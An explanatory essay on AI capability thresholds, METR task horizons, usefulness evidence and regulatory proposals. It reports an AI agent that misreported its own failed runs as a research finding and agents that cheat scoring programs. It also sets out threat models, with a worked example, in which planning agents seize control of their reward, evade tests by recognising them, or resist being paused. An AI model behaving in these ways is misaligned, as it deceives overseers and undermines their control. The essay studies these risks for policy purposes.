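# Economic usefulness and danger in general capability thresholds for AI

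## What capability thresholds and task horizons are

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator must take further action, such as testing a model more thoroughly, guarding it more closely or delaying its release. AI companies write these thresholds into safety frameworks, which are public documents that set out in advance how a company will respond as its models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such promises "if-then commitments". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies it compared in 2025. New laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require companies to have such frameworks.

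A threshold has three parts: a measure, a level on that measure, and a consequence for reaching the level. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The measure is training compute, the level is 10²⁵ operations, and the consequence is the presumption of risk, which brings extra duties. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used the same measure with a level ten times higher and a milder consequence, a duty to report. Compute is only a proxy for ability, so a capability threshold in the strict sense uses a tested ability as the measure instead.

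Disputes about usefulness and danger can concern the measure, the level or the consequence, and an objection to one is not necessarily an objection to the others. A critic may argue that the measure rises with everything customers pay for and has no special connection with harm. Or the measure may be sound but the level so low that ordinary office software reaches it. The consequence matters just as much, because a week of extra tests on a harmless model costs a company little, while a ban on releasing it could cost a great deal.

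Most company thresholds are targeted, meaning that they concern a single ability. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces, applies to a model that would help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. The wording of a targeted threshold also matters. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its "High" cyber level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the additional harm to expect, so one model could pass OpenAI's level and not yet Google DeepMind's. A general trigger is based on broad ability instead. For example, a company would be using a general trigger if it promised to run its full set of hazard tests on every model that can complete eight-hour tasks, whatever the tasks are about.

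### How METR calculates a task horizon

The "eight hours" in that promise is a task horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need for it. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as the "time horizon". METR's web page of results for successive models, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it as the human task duration at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

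The calculation starts with a collection of tasks, which numbers 228 in the version METR adopted in January 2026. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the result. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes 56 minutes. At the long end, an engineer needs about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

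METR times paid professionals as they do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a threshold. When METR released the 228-task suite, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

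Agents then attempt the same tasks, about six times each. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and every run ends up as a success or a failure. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to success against the logarithm of human time:

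$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* to complete, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%.

Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than two hours, so the log-odds are −1.2. That gives odds of about 0.30 to 1, or a 23% chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, run the sum backwards. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3. The task must therefore be 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes. The whole curve for this agent looks like this:

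| Human time for the task | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formula showing that the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. In the example, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, so the slope of 0.6 per doubling would appear there as about 0.87, but the answers are the same.) A horizon threshold needs a success rate as well as a number of hours, because with this slope an agent with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

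METR is still revising the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

### What the number does not mean

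The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

The 50% partly reflects chance on each task, but it also reflects a mix of tasks that an agent reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon a little above two hours attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of agent-task pairs, all the runs had the same result, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted success probabilities. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent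 can do at all, and the time a task takes humans is a rough guide to that.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. The people METR timed were new to each project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who knows the project would be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own coding issues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which involves other people and has no program to score the result. The November update includes an example of less tidy work. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's employees considered useful, Newsroom America reports.

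Horizons vary with the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also cautioned that some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The same caution ought to apply to harm, since an eight-hour horizon on software tasks does not show that an agent could carry out a criminal project that would take an expert eight hours.

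METR uses "long task" to mean work that people can't easily divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one.

The last misreading is to treat a measured horizon as precise, which may be the most awkward problem for a threshold. Error bars have historically run to a factor of about two in each direction, so a measured horizon of six hours could mean anything from three to 12. METR marked measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task suite as unreliable. In a March note on its statistical model, METR (2026) named task selection as the largest source of uncertainty and reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered the horizons of recent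 models by up to 20%. If a legal duty had begun at a fixed number of hours, that correction alone could have moved a model from above the threshold to below it.

The human completion times are another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The measure is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a given model has passed a given time horizon.

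Equal proportional increases in task horizon need not reflect equal increases in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A threshold can fail in two ways. The first is a false alarm, in which a model crosses the threshold without posing the danger it was meant to detect. The company that tests every model with an eight-hour horizon for hazards would have a false alarm if a model passed eight hours because it had become very good at repairing accounting software, but was no help to anyone who wanted to build a weapon or attack a network. The second is a missed alarm, in which a dangerous model stays below the threshold. For example, a model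 with a one-hour horizon on software tasks might be able to talk a novice through the hardest step in making a biological weapon.

Lowering the threshold to four hours would lead the company to test more harmless models but miss fewer dangerous ones, and raising it to 16 hours would do the opposite. To reduce both errors, the company would need a measure that tracks danger more closely. How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger, since an unnecessary round of tests is a much smaller loss than an unnecessary ban.

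Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, because they wanted to know when it might be capable, on its own, of "large economic value and potential catastrophic actions." Customers will pay for agents that can plan a long piece of work, notice mistakes and recover from them, but attackers could use the same skills. It is therefore unclear whether any level of horizon can mark danger, since a longer horizon also makes agents more valuable.

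## Why a horizon threshold might fire on all useful progress

A critic can turn that doubt into an argument against horizon thresholds in general:

1. Progress that makes AI agents more valuable also lengthens their horizons.
2. No level of horizon separates harmless agents from dangerous ones.
3. A developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on costly duties.
4. So a horizon threshold slows down useful AI in general, without singling out the dangerous models.

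This wording of the objection is a reconstruction, not any one critic's statement. The objection should appeal most to people who would rather regulate what customers do with AI than regulate the models themselves. Suppose a company has an agent that moves old databases onto new software, and its engineers teach the agent to notice and repair its own mistakes. Customers are pleased, but the agent's horizon rises from six hours to nine, and under an eight-hour threshold the company must now pay for hazard tests.

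Apart from the cost of the duties, the strength of the objection depends on what the critic means by saying that no level of horizon separates harmless agents from dangerous ones. The objection is weak if it means only that there is no sharp line. No particular speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving, but speed limits are still useful because fast cars do more damage. The critic needs the stronger claim that, wherever a regulator sets the level, the models above it are hardly more likely to be dangerous than models picked at random.

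### How much an alarm tells a regulator

That would be a serious problem. Suppose two of 20 new models are dangerous. A horizon trigger flags both, along with 15 of the 18 harmless ones. A targeted test flags both dangerous models and only three harmless ones.

| | Horizon trigger | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 15 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
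| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 2 in 17 (12%) | 2 in 5 (40%) |
| Harmless models cleared | 3 | 15 |

Before any testing, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An alarm from the horizon trigger raises that to 12%, so the regulator has learned almost nothing about whether the model is dangerous. An alarm from the targeted test raises it to 40%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where the difference comes from:

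$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Before testing, the odds that a model is dangerous are 2 to 18, or one to nine. An alarm multiplies those odds by the share of dangerous models the test flags divided by the share of harmless models it flags. Both tests flag every dangerous model, but the horizon trigger also flags 15 of the 18 harmless ones, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 1.2. An alarm from the targeted test multiplies them by 6. If every model crossed the horizon trigger, the multiplier would be 1 and an alarm would carry no information. The regulator could then get the same result by ordering tests of every new model, without paying to measure horizons.

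However, the comparison favors the targeted test by assuming that it never misses a dangerous model. If it missed one of the two, a model that set off the alarm would have a 25% chance of being dangerous, which is still higher than 12%. But one of the 16 models the regulator cleared would be dangerous. A regulator might reasonably prefer 15 unnecessary rounds of testing to clearing a dangerous model.

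Whether real horizon triggers are this uninformative depends on how closely an agent's horizon correlates with its usefulness, and on what share of long-horizon agents are dangerous.

### Longer horizons without more useful agents

In early 2025 the best agents had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, which seems long enough to save a programmer a good deal of work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether AI did save programmers time. The 16 experienced developers in the trial had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly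 every job, whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude models.

The developers' jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

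Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on the jobs they knew best. This fits the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, which implies that a one-hour horizon might correspond to only three to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time.

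In the trial, agents with hour-long horizons gave no speed-up to a group of skilled programmers doing their ordinary work. Becker and colleagues point out that someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, could still have gained a lot from AI tools in early 2025.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones used newer tools on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

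By then the experiment had become hard to run, mainly because developers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some jobs out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each job had taken. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the study was missing the people and jobs that AI helps most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further and describes the new data as suggesting a "material acceleration".

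Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the value AI adds, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks quick. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they were creating with AI. Using AI to build an interactive dashboard might save a researcher a great deal of time compared with building it by hand, but it adds much less value if the researcher would otherwise have used a plain chart.

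For these developers, then, horizon probably rose before usefulness did, which is evidence against treating horizon as simply a measure of usefulness. A one-hour threshold in early 2025 would have fired on tools that were slowing experienced maintainers down. This doesn't contradict the critic's claim that valuable progress lengthens horizons. To refute that claim, agents would have to become more valuable while their horizons stayed the same.

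### More useful agents without longer horizons

This can happen in several ways, and the simplest is a price cut. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, down from $50 for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model also produces output up to 30% faster, and customers who pay double can have it up to 2.5 times faster still.

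Fable 5.2 is also more capable than its predecessor, so its release doesn't isolate the effect of price and speed. But if Anthropic had changed only those two things, more customers would have found the model worth using, and its horizon would hardly have changed because METR already gives agents generous budgets. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond five million.

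The software around a model can also do more for its usefulness to customers than for its horizon. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes with METR's agent software, but less than an hour with Codex, the software that OpenAI sells for its coding models. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different way of working than METR's tasks require.

Reliability is a subtler case. Take the agent from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, and suppose that its developer makes it much more dependable on short jobs, so that the slope doubles to 1.2. Its success rate on 15-minute tasks rises from 86% to 97%, and its 80% horizon rises from 24 minutes to 54. For a customer with many short jobs, the agent may have gone from a nuisance to something worth paying for. The 50% horizon is still two hours, so a threshold based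 on it would not register the change. (The agent would also have become worse at eight-hour tasks, with a success rate of about 8% instead of 23%.)

Judgment matters too, because work that is mostly right can still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or outright rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

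Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the set of tasks because Fable 5.1 usually gets a chart right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An agent's value may therefore jump when its work becomes good enough to use without repairs, even if its underlying ability has grown only a little. Agents are still some way from that point on most of Epoch's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

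#### The Remote Labor Index

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to give agents paid work and ask whether a client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. An agent produces the finished work from the client's brief and files. Three people compare it with the professional's version, and the project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

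In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded at the cheaper jobs. Common failures included corrupted files and videos that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate by mid-2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, were both at about 21%. In 13 months, AI went from failing nearly all of this work to completing about two in five projects.

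The improvement came from the agents' setup as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours for each project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The index is therefore a poor measure of the model alone, but a customer doesn't much care whether the improvement came from the model or the software around it.

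We can use the same projects to test whether horizon describes paid work at all, because Mazeika and colleagues recorded how long each one took the professional. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

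The horizon formula gives meaningless results on data like this. If an agent succeeds on 15.8% of ten-hour projects and its success rate barely changes with project length, a slope of 0.05 would give it a 50% horizon of about three millionths of a second. With a slope of −0.05, meaning that success rises slightly with length, the formula would put the 50% point at about 13 million years. A regulator therefore couldn't set a horizon threshold for freelance work in general and would have to rely on horizons from software tasks.

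Software ability and performance on paid work both improved, but by very different amounts. Anthropic reports that between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, while the rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled, from 17.9% to 41.3%.

The critic's claim about valuable progress is therefore true as a tendency across generations of models, though not of every improvement. The tendency still gives the objection force, because companies rarely release a cheaper or more dependable model that is no better at long tasks. Most commercially important releases would move towards the threshold, so a horizon trigger could easily fire on most of the models that customers want, even if it didn't fire on all useful progress.

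### When frequent alarms are correct

The claim that no level of horizon separates harmless agents from dangerous ones is harder to defend, at least for short horizons. METR cited a short horizon as part of its case that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of speeding up AI research more than tenfold or of "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and defend the resources they need to run independently of humans.

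METR projected that, if the trend continued, OpenAI's models would still have horizons below 20 hours six months later, and judged this too short for either danger. To speed up research tenfold, agents would have to work with almost no supervision, because checking code in detail can take more than a tenth of the time it takes to write. METR also noted that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

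So horizon may be better at clearing models than at picking out the dangerous ones. In the example of the 20 models, the three that the horizon trigger cleared were all harmless. But METR did not assess misuse, including help with biological weapons, where a model with a short horizon might still be dangerous. Horizon also can't clear the leading models once their horizons are long, and early in 2026 METR described its 228-task suite as nearly saturated.

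Once horizons are that long, a horizon trigger fires on nearly every leading model. That alone doesn't show that it fires too often, because a good detector should fire often if danger is common. If 12 of the 20 models in the example were dangerous, and the trigger flagged all 12 and five of the eight harmless ones, it would still flag 17 models, but 71% of its alarms would be correct instead of 12%. The critic therefore needs evidence that the flagged models are mostly harmless.

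An alarm would have been correct for at least one of the most useful models. Fable 5.2 has the highest reported score on the Remote Labor Index, and Anthropic says it is advanced enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Anthropic therefore sells it with safeguards that block some requests and pass many others to less capable models. Approved organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

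This example also shows how a regulator could overcount false alarms. If a trigger leads a company to add safeguards and they work, no harm follows, and the alarm looks unnecessary in hindsight. To count fairly, the regulator has to consider what people could have done with the model if the company had released it without those safeguards.

One developer's judgment of one model is not enough to show that most capable agents are dangerous. If most are, there is also less reason to measure horizons, because a regulator could test every model. In the example with 12 dangerous models, testing all 20 would catch the same 12 and require only three more unnecessary rounds of tests than the horizon trigger.

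## Why generality and long-range agency might themselves be the hazard

Testing every model protects people only if the tests can find the dangerous ones. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests are unlikely to do so for what they call long-term planning agents. They think an agent that plans over long periods far better than people can is hazardous with almost any goal. If they are right, a threshold based on planning horizon would roughly identify the dangerous systems, even though customers pay for the same ability.

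### Why an agent might gain by removing human control

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. The main example comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a developer gives an AI system a numerical reward for good results and so strengthens the behaviour that led to them. For an agent of this kind the argument goes:

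1. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over a long period.
2. People control the reward, and at some point they will withhold it.
3. The agent could therefore collect more by taking control of the reward and stopping people from interfering.
4. An agent that plans far better than people will find a way to do this if there is one.

A hypothetical example shows why the length of the period over which an agent maximizes reward matters. Suppose the agent can earn at most one point of reward a day, and averages 0.8 points for honest work. Seizing control of the reward would take 30 days of preparation, during which the agent would earn nothing. The attempt would then have a 90% chance of securing one point a day from then on, and if it failed the agent would earn nothing more. Over 100 days, honest work earns 80 points and the attempt earns 63 on average. Over ten years,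 honest work earns 2,920 and the attempt 3,258. The attempt is the better plan for any period longer than 270 days. Ability matters too, because if the chance of success were below 80%, honest work would be better over any period.

In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen set out the assumptions behind an earlier, more technical version of the argument. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits justify it. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would bring more reward, and trying this must not have major drawbacks. There must also be some way for the agent to succeed. After a takeover, the chance of an interruption would never fall to zero, so the agent could always gain by using more energy and resources to reduce it. Cohen thinks human extinction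 would be a likely side effect.

The most questionable assumption is that training produces an agent that pursues reward at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. They had rewarded it for collecting the coin, but it had learned a different goal that happened to fit the training levels. This weakens the argument about reward, but the danger remains because people could get in the way of almost any other long-range goal too. Cohen and colleagues extend their conclusion to all long-term planning agents.

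The argument also may not apply to language models. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that these models were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human text. An agent that only imitates people should act about as competently as people do, so Cohen would exempt pure imitators from regulation. This reasoning is less reassuring now than it was in 2024. Six months after the interview, *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), attributed the latest advance in AI partly to greater use of reinforcement learning.

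### Why passing a test might prove little

If evaluators test whether an agent would escape human control by giving it a real chance to do so, the test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. They can offer a fake chance instead, for example by running the agent on an isolated network that looks like the internet, but this works only while the agent can't tell the difference. An agent that recognises the test has a good reason to behave well, since its developer will release it only if it passes.

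Safe agents pass the test, and so do dangerous agents clever enough to recognise it. If both nearly always pass, then by Bayes' rule a pass barely changes the odds that an agent is dangerous. Cohen also worries that this failure would come without warning. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers correctly showing that a method catches dangerous agents, and the method could still fail on the first agent able to recognise the test.

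Researchers can still catch some deceptive behaviour with today's tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite several reports of it in leading models. The argument is about future agents that are better at recognising tests, and no one knows how far off they are or whether test designers will keep up.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. A regulator would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer had used enough resources to make dangerous abilities possible, even if nobody had observed them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that training compute is the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest for identifying such systems.

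### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

The argument so far applies to agents that have a long-range goal, whereas a horizon threshold detects agents that complete long tasks. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that these are mostly the same agents. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense that makes no claim about feelings or inner states. An AI system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. For example, a chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent moves.

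Long real-world tasks constantly go wrong in ways no one planned for. Suppose an agent is moving a company's database to new software. If the disk fills up, it finds more space, and if a password expires, it finds another way to log in. If each setback changed its goal, it would never finish. Soares therefore thinks that an agent good at long tasks will be good at returning to its target after each obstacle. The worry is that it might treat an employee who tries to pause the migration as another obstacle to get around.

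Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developer intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good food, warm nights and admiring friends. For most of history, pursuing these wants led to descendants, but birth control now lets people pursue them without having children.

Some evidence suggests that a trait like this underlies performance on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which would produce high correlations between many pairs of tests. The results also don't show whether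 adaptable models resist being paused.

The best reply to Soares is that this kind of wanting may be easy to control. A language model that keeps finding ways around obstacles to what a user asked for meets Soares's definition, but the user can then type a different request and the model will pursue that instead. The danger comes from goals that people can't see or can't change, and an agent's skill at long tasks doesn't show that it has such a goal.

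In a review published with Soares's post, the reviewer accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but denies that disaster follows. An agent could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, as many people do, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. Training could also shape the agent's goal so that betraying its users never looks attractive, or people could choose not to build autonomous agents for long tasks. The reviewer still considers the link important. An investor who complains that AI can't yet run a company and a safety researcher who is relieved that it doesn't pursue long-range goals are describing the same fact, so the progress the investor wants would worry the researcher.

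### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Persistence alone doesn't make a system hard to control. A thermostat is persistent. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that the most serious danger comes from combining three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
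- Generality is strong if it performs a wide range of tasks, including ones its developer did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car is autonomous, but it has no knowledge of computer security or persuasion that it could use to escape its operators' control. Bengio and colleagues say the same of narrow systems in general, but explain that the leading models are not narrow because broad training produces better models, by letting them reason by analogy between subjects. Broad training can also produce skills that no one trained for. The possibility of such skills is perhaps the best argument for a general trigger, because a targeted threshold can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. METR likewise expects the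 first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general.

Aguirre would base regulation on how many of the properties are strong:

| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple chatbot | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Self-driving car | Nothing | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | MuZero, which mastered several games | Registration | Evidence of safety and independent audits, with official approval |
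| Three | An expert-level general agent | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch that no one can remove |

Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if no one proved them at fault. They could avoid it by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety. Aguirre would prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running above a set speed, until countries agreed to lift the limit.

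The leading agents of late 2026 are hard to place in this scheme. Claude Fable 5.2 completes many-step projects in many fields, but no model that Epoch AI tested did the work of Epoch's staff to the standard of an employee. Anthropic would have needed official approval before training Fable 5.2 only if this level of ability counts as expert-level across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre's account also reveals a weakness in using time horizon as a general trigger. Because most of METR's tasks involve software, a long horizon may be good evidence of autonomy and intelligence but is weak evidence of generality. A regulator who accepted Aguirre's view might require an eight-hour horizon in several unrelated fields before the threshold applied. That would reduce false alarms from specialist coding agents, but it would require measuring how long humans take to do many more kinds of work.

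The three properties do not cover every danger either. Aguirre suggests that an expert system for virology should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The rules would combine a general trigger with targeted thresholds for cases like this.

Aguirre also questions whether such agents would be as useful as their buyers expect. *Control Inversion*, a later paper by Aguirre, argues that autonomous systems will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it to their users, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). A manager who lets an agent make every purchasing decision saves time at first, but may later be unable to judge or reverse those decisions. If Aguirre is right, revenue overstates the usefulness of the most autonomous agents.

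### Limiting unsupervised actions

Autonomy is the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to restrict after a developer has built a model. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. Osogami considers training compute a poor guide to danger when an agent gets much of its skill from reasoning at length while it works.

A developer would send the regulator a list of the actions an agent may take on its own, a limit on how many it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a message or calling another program, would need to count toward the limit. The regulator would raise the limit gradually. For example, it could allow 100 actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of up to 99 carried very low risk. An agent that reached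 its limit would stop or consult a person.

Probably no one could collect that evidence. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million sequences of five actions and about ten trillion sequences of ten, so tests would cover a tiny fraction of them. An agent waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would also have a perfect record at 99 actions. Osogami recognises that agents could behave harmlessly until some date after release, which is a problem for any rule that relies on past behaviour.

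The list of actions is also a problem, because "run a program" could count as a single action even though the program could do thousands of things. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for release if its permitted actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Applied strictly, this standard might rule out most coding agents, because they are meant to write and run new programs.

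An advantage of the proposal over a horizon threshold is that it restricts how people use a model, not how capable the model is. An agent could work through a 40-hour task in bursts of 50 actions, with a person checking its work after each burst. If the task took 1,000 actions and each check took ten minutes, the customer would spend a little over three hours on supervision. That is a real burden, but the customer would still get most of the benefit.

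### Usefulness without a long-range agent

Perhaps customers could have the benefits without any long-range agent. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the best-known version of this idea, a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, many separate systems each perform a limited task and together provide a broad range of abilities, and none needs a long-range goal of its own.

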